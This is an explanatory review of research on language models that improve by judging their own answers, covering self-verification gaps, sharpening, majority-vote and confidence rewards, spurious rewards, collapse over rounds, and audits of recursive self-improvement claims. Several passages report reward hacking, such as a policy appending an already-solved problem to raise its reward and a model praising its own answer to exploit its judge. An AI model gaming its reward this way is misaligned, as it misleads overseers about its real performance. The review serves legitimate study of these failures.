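Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 much faster than they can factor 8,633. If a language model has a similar advantage when it judges answers, its verdicts can teach it to answer better. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage with the *generation-verification gap*,

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

Here J(f) is the true average score of model f's answers. The first term is the average score of the same answers after reweighting them by model g's verdicts, for instance by dropping every answer g rejects. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

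Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, as a judge, accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct and 18 wrong ones, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 64%. The gap is the 24-point increase over the original 40%. The *relative gap* divides this by the room for improvement, which gives 24/60 = 0.4. Song and colleagues compute the relative gap for each question and then average. A judge that accepts every answer has a gap of zero, even if 90% of the answers, and therefore 90% of its verdicts, are correct.

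Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had each model judge its own answers. On two sets of mathematics problems, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned in writing before giving a score, meaning that the answers they rated highly were more accurate than their answers overall. With this method of judging, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pre-training. The absolute gap didn't, because a better model makes fewer errors for the judge to find. When one model judged another's answers, the gap was wider if the judge was stronger and narrower if the model that wrote the answers was stronger.

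The gains were modest for Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Filtering by a single kind of verdict raised accuracy by 1.3 to 5.3 points, and requiring answers to pass three kinds of check raised it by about 4 to 8 points.

Filtering a model's answers by its own judgments often did not improve accuracy. The smallest models gained nothing with nearly every judging method, and some medium-sized models gained nothing when they labelled answers "correct" or "incorrect" without reasoning first. When scoring answers out of ten, every model gave a 10 more often than any other score. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering by its verdicts added less than one percentage point. A model needs much the same knowledge to recognise the right name as to produce it.

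The Sudoku results are more surprising, because checking a filled grid is far easier in theory than solving one. On 4 × 4 puzzles, Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from checking their solutions, while filtering solutions this way raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. Even when a task is easy to check in theory, a model therefore benefits from checking only if it can do the check itself.

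*Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluation is easier than generation even for small models. In its experiments, models from Google's FLAN-T5 family wrote sentences containing given words, then judged whether each sentence was correct.

| Model | Sentences that people judged correct | Model's verdicts that were right |
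|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Large (780 million parameters) | 27% | 42% |
| FLAN-T5-XL (3 billion) | 39% | 54% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL (11 billion) | 60% | 66% |

The second column is higher in every row, but the two percentages aren't comparable. The smallest model got 73% of its sentences wrong, so it could have judged 73% of them correctly by always answering "no". In another of their tests, which is more informative, a model could answer a reasoning question again after rejecting its first attempt. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 57.2% on logic puzzles with three objects, but fell from 13.7% to 10.6% on tracking five shuffled objects. Using the verdicts as rewards in training raised average accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 31.2% to 37.1%.

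These models are old, and newer ones check mathematics much better. But poor checking hasn't disappeared, as the overconfident reviews in Kaddour and colleagues' programming tests show.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues look for the unused knowledge in the probabilities a model already assigns to its answers. They define *sharpening* as any process that shifts a model towards answers with a high self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. Most of their theory uses the simplest such score, the log-probability of the whole answer.

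A model can need training to give its own most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 60% and B with 40%. After A, three endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After B, one ending has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with A and never reaches the 36% answer. Finding the most probable answer can be intractable, even though computing the probability of a given answer is easy.

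With log-probability as the reward, the usual objective with a penalty for drifting from the reference model has the solution

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{base}(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

At β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. If the second round uses the new model both as the reference and to compute the reward, it squares and rescales the probabilities again, giving 0.84 and 0.16.

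Sharpening makes the first answer more likely whether or not it is correct. If it is correct, two rounds raise accuracy on the question from 60% to 84%. If the second answer is the correct one, they lower accuracy from 40% to 16%. Sharpening therefore helps only when a model's most likely answers are better than its typical ones. Across many questions with these same probabilities, if the most likely answer is correct on 70% of them, two rounds raise average accuracy from 54% to 63%. If it is correct on only 30%, they lower average accuracy from 46% to 37%.

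In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the answers a model rated more probable were usually more likely to be correct. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question and kept the most probable one. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and it beat always picking the most probable next token in many cases but not all. For Llama-3.2-3B, the probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, and an older GPT-3.5 model favoured answers too short to contain any reasoning. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on its most probable answers raised its accuracy by 19% in relative terms on competition-style mathematics, but by only 2% on school mathematics. Both figures are for the best checkpoint in each run, so a developer without an answer key to identify that checkpoint might see smaller gains.

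Training can only reinforce a favourite answer that turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure how hard this is with a *coverage coefficient*,

$$C_{cov} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{base}(y^*(x)\,|\,x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the model's most probable answer to x. If that answer has a probability of 5% on every question, the coefficient is 20. If its probability is only 0.1% on a tenth of the questions, the coefficient jumps to 118. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to this coefficient. It is a relative of the concentrability coefficient in fitted value iteration. Deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage, but the proof requires models with a simple structure.

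### A guarantee for repeated rounds

Fu and colleagues extend this theory to many rounds. They ask on what share of prompts the final model still gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n pairs of answers each, this share is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),$$

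with q = 1/(1 + √(nc)) and ignoring logarithmic factors. The number $\kappa_0$ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the effect of a poor start fades. Fu and colleagues present this as the reason why self-rewarding works.

The proof assumes that the reward is the current model's log-probability, so it does not cover written verdicts like those of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models. It also assumes that the network can represent the exact solution of each round's training problem. Finally, in every round and on every prompt, the model's most probable answer must have a probability of at least c, and its log-probability must exceed that of the second most probable answer by at least γ.

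"Works" here means that the model puts most of its probability on one answer. That answer doesn't have to be correct, or even the one the model favoured at the start, so a model that replies to every prompt with the same sentence, with certainty, would meet the goal perfectly.

The assumptions also imply that rounds after the first can improve the bound by at most a factor of two. The minimum confidence c applies to the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed 1/c. The expression in brackets is therefore at most 2/√(nc) after one round and never falls below 1/√(nc).

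### Majority votes as rewards

A model almost never repeats the exact wording of a long answer. If each token has a probability of 90%, a particular text of 100 tokens appears about once in 38,000 samples. Final answers repeat much more often, so sharpening those is more practical. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 solutions to each problem and treat the most common final answer as if it were correct. Solutions that end with that answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. They then train the model on these rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning.

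Training used the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers. The table shows accuracy on each benchmark, in per cent, before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a broader set of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
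| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

A model trained on its own majority votes can become more accurate than the vote that supplied its first labels. On AMC, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote. Zuo and colleagues explain that they take a new vote at every step, so the labels improve along with the model. Training on one benchmark also improved results on others, which suggests that what the model learns from one question helps it answer others.

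The same small model may have learned mainly to stop rambling and state its answer. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, its accuracy rose from 26% to 71% after training, while its average response fell from 2,339 tokens to 624, under a 3,072-token limit. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22% to 39%.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME, the majority answer was correct only 37% of the time at the start, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. When the majority answer is wrong, a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of zero, which Zuo and colleagues call a lucky hit. But this accuracy figure makes the rewards look better than they are. Suppose 10 of 64 solutions share a wrong answer, 5 are correct, and the rest are wrong in other ways. Then 49 of the 64 rewards are right, or 77%, but all 10 positive rewards go to the wrong answer.

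*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of wrong majority votes. The first is too few samples. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, the wrong answer wins about one in six majority votes with 64 samples, but only about one in a thousand with 640. The second is that the model's most common answer is wrong, in which case more samples make the vote more likely to pick it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training then rewards the popular wrong answer, which increases its share of the vote.

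A vote also discards most of the information in the samples. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote ignores every minority answer, however good the reasoning behind it.

### Confidence as a reward

A reward can also come from the model's next-token probabilities, with no final answers to compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduce a method called Intuitor, which rewards a response o for its *self-certainty*,

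$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} D_{KL}(U\,\|\,p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at position i, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The score is zero when the model assigns all tokens equal probability, and it rises as the probability concentrates on fewer tokens.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three different rewards, using the same algorithm (GRPO) each time.

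| Reward | School mathematics (GSM8K) | MATH-500 | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding a model's self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and better on code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reward encourages the model to explain its reasoning before it answers, which also helps it write programs.

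Some of the larger gains started from very low scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on school mathematics, but before training it mostly produced repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format. It can't have learned arithmetic from its own confidence, so the training must have made existing skills usable.

Freezing the judge backfired in this case. When the original model kept computing the confidence scores, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append an easy problem it had already solved, which raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. The policy didn't learn to do this when the current model computed the scores. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with written safety verdicts, where freezing the judge limited the damage, so neither choice is safe in general.

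### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that improves after training on its own verdicts does so because of them. It replaced the reward with worse and worse substitutes. The gains below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
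| Majority vote of the starting model | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers only | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The majority-vote reward beats the random reward by only 5.7 points, so most of its gain might not come from the content of the votes. The useless rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models. Shao and colleagues also retested TTRL, which consistently helped Qwen models but often gave no gain on others. Zuo and colleagues, however, report gains for Llama and Mistral.

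One proposed explanation for why random rewards can improve a model's mathematics is that training reinforces a useful habit the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code that it never runs. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with such code and 28.0% without it. Training on useless rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. But if those two accuracies stayed the same, using code in every answer would raise overall accuracy only to 60.9%, an increase about half as large as the one from random rewards.

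Shao and colleagues attribute the growth of this habit to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can reach the lower limit but never the upper one. Random updates therefore tend to favour what the model already writes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. It objects that the bias from clipping is too small and that gains also appear in models outside the Qwen family, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate.

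Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark of new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Mao and colleagues show that contamination can't explain all of the gains from random rewards. They generated new arithmetic problems and used them to train versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. Early versions learned almost nothing, even from correct rewards. A version from the end of general pre-training gained 79.5 points of accuracy on average from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. A version saved shortly afterwards, once the original training had moved on to curated, task-focused text, gained 26.8 points on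 average from random rewards.

In a further test, these last two versions trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later version wrote the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. The effect therefore depends on what is already in the learner's weights. It also depends on the prompt. When random tokens replaced the problems but the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, training raised one version's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

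These gains are unreliable. The average gain of 26.8 points came mainly from four of eight runs, and was the highest among twelve versions saved after the switch to task-focused text. Only three of the twelve gained more than 10 points on average, and the worst lost 11.8. A developer would need an answer key to know which run to keep. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about correctness, but using an answer key to choose the best run would add that information.

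An experiment on self-judgment therefore needs a control with random rewards, on more than one family of models. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the model collapsed with random rewards but improved steadily with self-certainty, so its confidence seems to have carried useful information, at least in that setting.

### The ceiling, and ways to raise it

According to the theory, a model can gain from its own judgments only if its samples include a correct answer and its judgments favour that answer over the wrong ones. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, 64 attempts will include at least one correct solution 47% of the time. A majority vote would almost certainly reject that solution, but a competent checker could pick it out.

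In Huang and colleagues' tests, nearly every model produced at least one correct answer in 50 samples for most questions, which suggests that recognising a correct answer was harder than producing one. But several of the tasks were multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, where 50 guesses cover every option. On open-ended problems, producing a correct answer may well be harder. Neither limit is permanent, since practice on easier questions can make correct answers to harder ones more likely.

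The information argument applies only to a closed loop, and many practical loops aren't closed. An agent that runs a test, or opens a real web page as in self-taught lookahead, receives facts that were not in its weights. A calculator or a Python interpreter is a borderline case, because its output follows logically from its input, but it performs steps that the model can't do reliably. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses tools to check answers before the vote, which can stop a popular wrong answer from winning.

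Strictly speaking, extra computation at judging time adds no information, but it can still raise the level of performance a model can reach. Voting over 64 solutions takes 64 times as much computation as producing one, and training then teaches the model to reach the winning answer in one attempt. An extra check helps more when its errors differ from those of the original answer. If a model misreads a problem and then writes a program to check its solution, the program may contain the same misreading and confirm the wrong answer.

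## Do the gains continue over repeated rounds?

Most experiments with self-rewarding models last only a few rounds. Yuan and colleagues ran two, and the version with a meta-judge was trained for four. A score that has risen twice could keep rising, level off or fall in the third round, and only longer experiments can show which. Long runs of ordinary reinforcement learning are also useful evidence, because in methods like TTRL every training step uses a new vote among the model's answers. A run of 1,000 steps is therefore equivalent to 1,000 very short rounds.

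The source of the evaluation seems to matter most. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the sources by reliability. Proof checkers come first because they never accept a false proof. Tests and other program runs come second, since a wrong program can still pass. Learned judges come third, and the model's own confidence or self-agreement comes last. Loops with higher-ranked evaluation have shown more improvement, though Chen, Wang and Qu call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

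### Loops with checkable answers

ReST-EM, a 2023 method from Google DeepMind, samples many solutions to problems with known answers or tests, keeps the ones that pass, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats the process. The answers and tests stay the same, so the evaluation can't drift between rounds. But the gains from a fixed set of problems eventually run out, because the model learns little from problems it always solves and has no correct solutions to train on for problems it never solves.

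Absolute Zero (2025) avoids this limit by having the model write its own problems. In one type of task, the model proposes a short program and an input, then predicts the output. A Python interpreter runs the program to get the correct answer. No person writes any questions or answers, yet every reward depends on a fact from outside the network's weights. Chen, Wang and Qu report that this kind of self-play works remarkably well when a program can check the results. They also describe a study which found that the survival of self-play depended on which data entered training and how firmly the reward was tied to an outside check. If either failed, self-play usually collapsed.

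Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee lasting gains. In work by Lin that the survey describes, models learned to write code from a pass-or-fail reward over several successive training campaigns. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero. Two standard restraints, penalising drift from a reference model and protecting the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, did not prevent this. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that training dynamics can cause a collapse even when the reward is not at fault.

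### Questions and answers from the same model

R-Zero, also from 2025, resembles Absolute Zero but has no interpreter to supply the answers. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and another, the Solver, tries to solve each one several times. The Solver's most common answer is treated as correct. Training rewards the Challenger for writing problems at the edge of the Solver's ability, as measured by how much the Solver's answers disagree.

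Disagreement among the Solver's answers can mean that a problem is hard or that it has no answer. If the problem is to find when a train travelling at 80 km/h will arrive, but the distance isn't given, the Solver may assume a different distance each time, so its answers vary as they would on a hard problem.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, investigated why models that learn from their own questions get worse over successive rounds. Invalid questions became more common each round, and filtering by answer consistency further increased their share of the training data. The variety of questions also collapsed in later rounds. Existing checks for variety compare wording, so they miss repeats of the same mathematical question in different words.

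The remedy first trains the Solver to reject invalid questions. The Solver's verdicts then help reward the question writer and filter the training data. A frozen copy of the base model also compares pairs of questions to check whether they really differ. Both checks still rely on a model's judgment, but noticing that a problem omits a necessary distance may be easier than solving a hard problem.

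### Long runs on votes and confidence

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested how long a model can learn without an answer key. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on checkable answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with the correct answers and once with majority votes, and tested both versions on AIME and AMC competition problems.

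At first, training on the votes worked as well as training on the correct answers, or better. As training continued, the model's answers agreed with each other more and more, so its measured reward kept rising. But the rewards became less accurate, and the competition scores fell.

Other label-free rewards showed the same rise and fall. He et al. tested five of them and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for drift and the number of answers per problem. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable ones collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. Rewarding an answer's total probability tended to produce very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty often produced answers padded with repeated tokens, which are easy to predict.

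The mathematics of majority voting suggests why this happens. If a share p of the model's solutions ends in the majority answer, the exact solution of one round of training, with drift penalty β, raises that share to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

At β = 1, an answer that starts with 40% of the solutions would reach 64%, 83%, 93% and 97% over four rounds. Real updates produce only part of this increase, so training takes longer. As with other forms of sharpening, a wrong answer's share grows just as fast as a right one's. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes a related problem, in which a confidently wrong model gives its own mistake too much reward and training then reinforces it.

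Using a confidence reward, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems for 100 passes. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more certain of it. The answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

Surprisingly, majority-vote training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Too much repetition can't explain the collapse, because the model saw each of the 32 problems 600 times and most problems in the largest set only once. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. With 512 problems, the model drifted about twice as far from its starting point as with 32.

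This may explain why TTRL worked well when Zuo and colleagues trained directly on benchmarks, some of which have only a few dozen problems. When He and colleagues trained on 40 AMC problems, the gains lasted for the whole run. But a stable gain doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the votes. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong still improved AIME scores, much as wrong rewards improved Qwen models in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

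The time a model takes to collapse can indicate how much it would gain from training on correct answers. Across seven models, the rewards became almost entirely wrong after 34 to 383 steps. When trained on correct answers, the model that collapsed first gained 0.4 points on AIME, while the one that lasted longest gained 17.1. A developer can therefore use a short label-free run to help choose which model to train, even if they discard the resulting model.

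One reward without an answer key avoided the decline. In Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with varying targets, the model wrote an arithmetic expression and then judged whether it reached the target. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but they later recovered, and true success kept rising. He and colleagues call this an external reward because arithmetic determines the right verdict, although the model still gives the verdict. The runs lasted only 500 to 600 steps, so they can't rule out a decline after 1,000.

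Self-critique can stall even when the model isn't being trained. In the Mirror Loop study, which Chen, Wang and Qu summarise, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models increasingly reworded their text instead. After a single outside check in the third round, the revisions added more new information again.

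### Two cycles of multi-agent training

A loop can also combine a model's judgments with information from tools. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MASS, a method for research tasks that have no answer key. MASS uses *workflows*, which are written plans for how a lead agent should divide a task among helper agents, in what order it should call them and what each should report back. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes the workflows, carries them out and judges the results.

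One cycle has three steps:

1. For each training task, the model proposes a workflow, runs it and compares the result with the best one so far. It keeps the winner and uses the comparison to propose the next workflow.
2. The model carries out the task 18 times with the best workflow, ranks the results by comparing them in pairs, and selects up to 15 records of successful work for training.
3. Fine-tuning trains the model on these records with the workflow removed from the prompt, so that it learns to organise the work without being told how.

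The nine training tasks came from finance, robotics and pharmacy. The model found a better workflow for eight of them, which gave 119 training records. To measure progress, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the models' work on three other tasks. Their verdicts were not used in training.

| Measure | Base model | After cycle 1 | After cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the base model on three new tasks | – | 53.9% | 69.9% |
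| ScienceAgentBench (scientific programming) | 28.8 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| DSBench (data science) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| Agreement with the outside judges | 73% | 91% | 93% |

The last row is remarkable because none of the training examples involved judging. The second cycle seems to have helped more than the first, since the model it produced beat the first cycle's model in 60.8% of comparisons. But two cycles and three test tasks are too few to establish a trend.

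The paper's headline figure is a 1.2- to 1.6-fold increase in score per output token on four research benchmarks after two cycles. This ratio can rise because outputs score higher or because they are shorter. On MLR-Bench, the score itself rose by about half, from 1.58 to 2.40. On DSBench, it rose by only 2%, which is within the noise, so nearly all of the gain in score per token there must come from shorter outputs. Performance on terminal tasks did not improve.

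MASS is not a closed loop, because its agents see the results of the programs they run, and GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks.

### Do a model's traits grow when it trains on its own text?

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained on another model's text can pick up a belief from it even if the belief never appears in the text. A developer therefore can't remove an unwanted trait just by deleting every sentence that expresses it. Over repeated rounds of training, such a trait might grow stronger.

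In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They trained a first model to show one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity. Each model then wrote the training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored each generation's answers for the trait from 1 to 100, and a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth generation or later counted as amplification.

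When each generation started from the original model and learned from its predecessor's chat answers, the trait usually persisted or faded. With enough data, one trait persisted for 20 generations without getting stronger. Amplification was rare and sensitive to small changes. In one setup, superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples, but faded almost to nothing when it was trained on 26. In a second experiment, where the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification.

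Preference optimisation gave a different result. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. The traits reliably grew when each cycle continued training from the latest weights, in some runs until they reached an extreme, but mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original weights. The continuing runs also reset the reference to the latest model every cycle, which puts no limit on the total drift, as in Fu and colleagues' analysis.

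These loops used a fixed rule, not a model, to judge answers. The rule was to prefer the newest answers, which always favoured more of the trait. Roe and colleagues use it to represent users who keep preferring a model's latest outputs.

Strong amplification usually damaged the text in other ways. In one run, the optimistic model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and a mystical model's sentences became short and repetitive. Roe and colleagues consider this a natural safeguard, since a developer would probably notice the damage. The safeguard is weakest under preference optimisation, where traits grow most reliably, because many of the optimistic models trained that way remained quite coherent as their trait grew.

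### Sixty runs with no criteria

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) removed the criteria for judging. Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, it chose its own reward from 0 to 9. In 30 runs, the model was asked only what reward it would give the answer. In another 30, it was told that it was in training and could use this chance to shape itself.

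Each run used GRPO for 600 steps, with 16 answers per prompt. The reply containing the rating earned a reward for giving a valid number, whatever the number was, so training didn't directly teach the model to give high ratings. It did reinforce the answers that the model rated highly.

All 60 runs ended somewhat differently, although they all started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order. Some models claimed human-like feelings or professed love for the universe. Others wrote like party loyalists or produced strings of hyphenated words. One called itself the Guardian Angel of China, although the starting model always correctly identified itself as Qwen3.5. Another learned to exploit the judge by praising its own answer as complete and deserving of full marks.

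One plausible explanation is that small chance differences between runs grew. If a slightly mystical answer happened to get a 9 early on, training made such answers more common and also changed the model that gave the next ratings. There was no answer key or written standard to keep the runs similar. In He and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the initial majority answers largely determined the outcome of training.

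Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and did not test the effect of most design choices. The untrained model always denied having feelings, but many trained versions claimed to have them. These claims are especially hard to interpret because many of the versions that made them also answered "yes" to almost any question. Zhong therefore also analysed the results without the models that said yes too often.

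*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that models trained to have different characters scored the same stories differently. Judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character. If one network both writes and judges, a change in its character during training could therefore make an 8 in the tenth round mean something different from an 8 in the first.

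Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could use it to test explanations like the one above quantitatively.

### Losing variety

Repeated training on a model's own judgments can also narrow the range of its answers, even while its average score improves. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt, and therefore a 99.6% chance of solving each at least once in eight attempts. If after training it always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, its success rate on a single attempt rises from 50% to 60%, but its success rate with eight attempts falls from 99.6% to 60%. Another round of training can't recover the missing solutions, because the model no longer produces them.

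*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) reports this kind of narrowing in Qwen3-4B-Base when trained on majority votes for MATH-500 problems. The model's success rate over several attempts fell, its reasoning got shorter, and its answers became less varied. Adding a reward for novel solutions improved accuracy while preserving variety. The reward keeps alternatives available for later rounds, though it doesn't make the votes more accurate.

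*Model collapse* is a more general loss of variety that affects models trained on the text of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that rare kinds of output disappear first and quality then degrades. Sampling alone can start this process. If a rare kind of answer makes up 1% of a model's output, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained only on a sample without that kind of answer may never produce it.

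Fresh data can bring the rare answer back. If ten of the 100 examples in every generation come from the original source, the chance that the rare answer appears among them at least once in 20 generations is 87%. Chen, Wang and Qu cite theoretical work that supports this. According to Zenil, models degenerate if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. Another analysis treats adding real data, rewarding variety and retrieving outside documents as versions of the same remedy.

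Collapse is thus a risk of closed loops, which receive no outside information. Filtering answers with tests adds some, but it removes wrong answers without restoring rare ones. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that nobody yet knows how little outside information is enough to prevent collapse.

### A better model or a better improver?

*Recursive self-improvement* usually means that a model gets better over several rounds and also gets better at producing further improvements. If the same procedure raises a model's score from 50 to 60 and then to 65, the model has improved twice, but the procedure hasn't improved.

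*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) sets out the evidence needed for three claims about self-improvement. To show that the final model is better, researchers must test it on tasks that weren't used to choose among versions, with a grader that doesn't share the training judge's errors. To show that gains accumulate, they must run such a test after every round. To show that the method is reliable, they must run the whole loop at least twice, because testing one finished model several times measures only the noise in the test.

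Showing that an improvement procedure has itself improved requires a *swap test*. Researchers give the earlier and later versions of the procedure the same starting model and the same budget, then compare the models they produce. If improvement is accelerating, repeated swap tests must show growing gains.

Few studies provide the evidence needed to tell whether gains continue over repeated rounds. Of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 60% tested the result on tasks that had not been used for selection, and 22% tested two or more complete reruns. Of the 26 that claimed to produce a better improvement procedure, 23 made some related comparison, but only four compared earlier and later procedures from identical starting points with equal budgets.

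Lee, Xu and colleagues ran something close to a swap test, in which the original model carried out workflows that the first-cycle model had developed. The results beat those from the original model's own workflows in 64% of comparisons, which suggests that the search for workflows had improved. However, the first-cycle model had also executed and judged the workflows during that search, so the test doesn't isolate its skill at writing them. Eight of the twelve tasks had also been used for training.

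They also replaced parts of the original search with a stronger model, GPT-5.5. Using it only as the judge helped less than using it both to judge and to write workflows. In this loop, at least, proposing good changes seems to have been harder than recognising them.

Strong final scores are much easier to find than evidence of how self-improvement produced them. Ornith (2026) attributes its open-source Ornith-1.5 models to a self-improvement loop in which the model proposes tasks, builds the tools and instructions for solving them, and trains on its attempts. The largest version scores 86.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. The score shows that the model is good at terminal tasks, but not how much the loop contributed or whether later rounds improved the model.

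Chen, Wang and Qu describe an industrial case in which a model improved but the process for training it did not, which its investigators call "scientific amnesia". A team repeatedly trained the model by preference optimisation. The model kept the behaviours it had learned, but the process accumulated no knowledge about how to run the next round.

In another 2026 survey with the same main title, Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that current systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. They find no proof yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Both surveys rely on published work, and Chen, Wang and Qu point out that the most advanced systems are inside companies that choose what to publish.

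| Loop | Source of evaluation | Length | Result on an outside measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code training in successive campaigns | Tests | Several campaigns | Rose, then collapsed |
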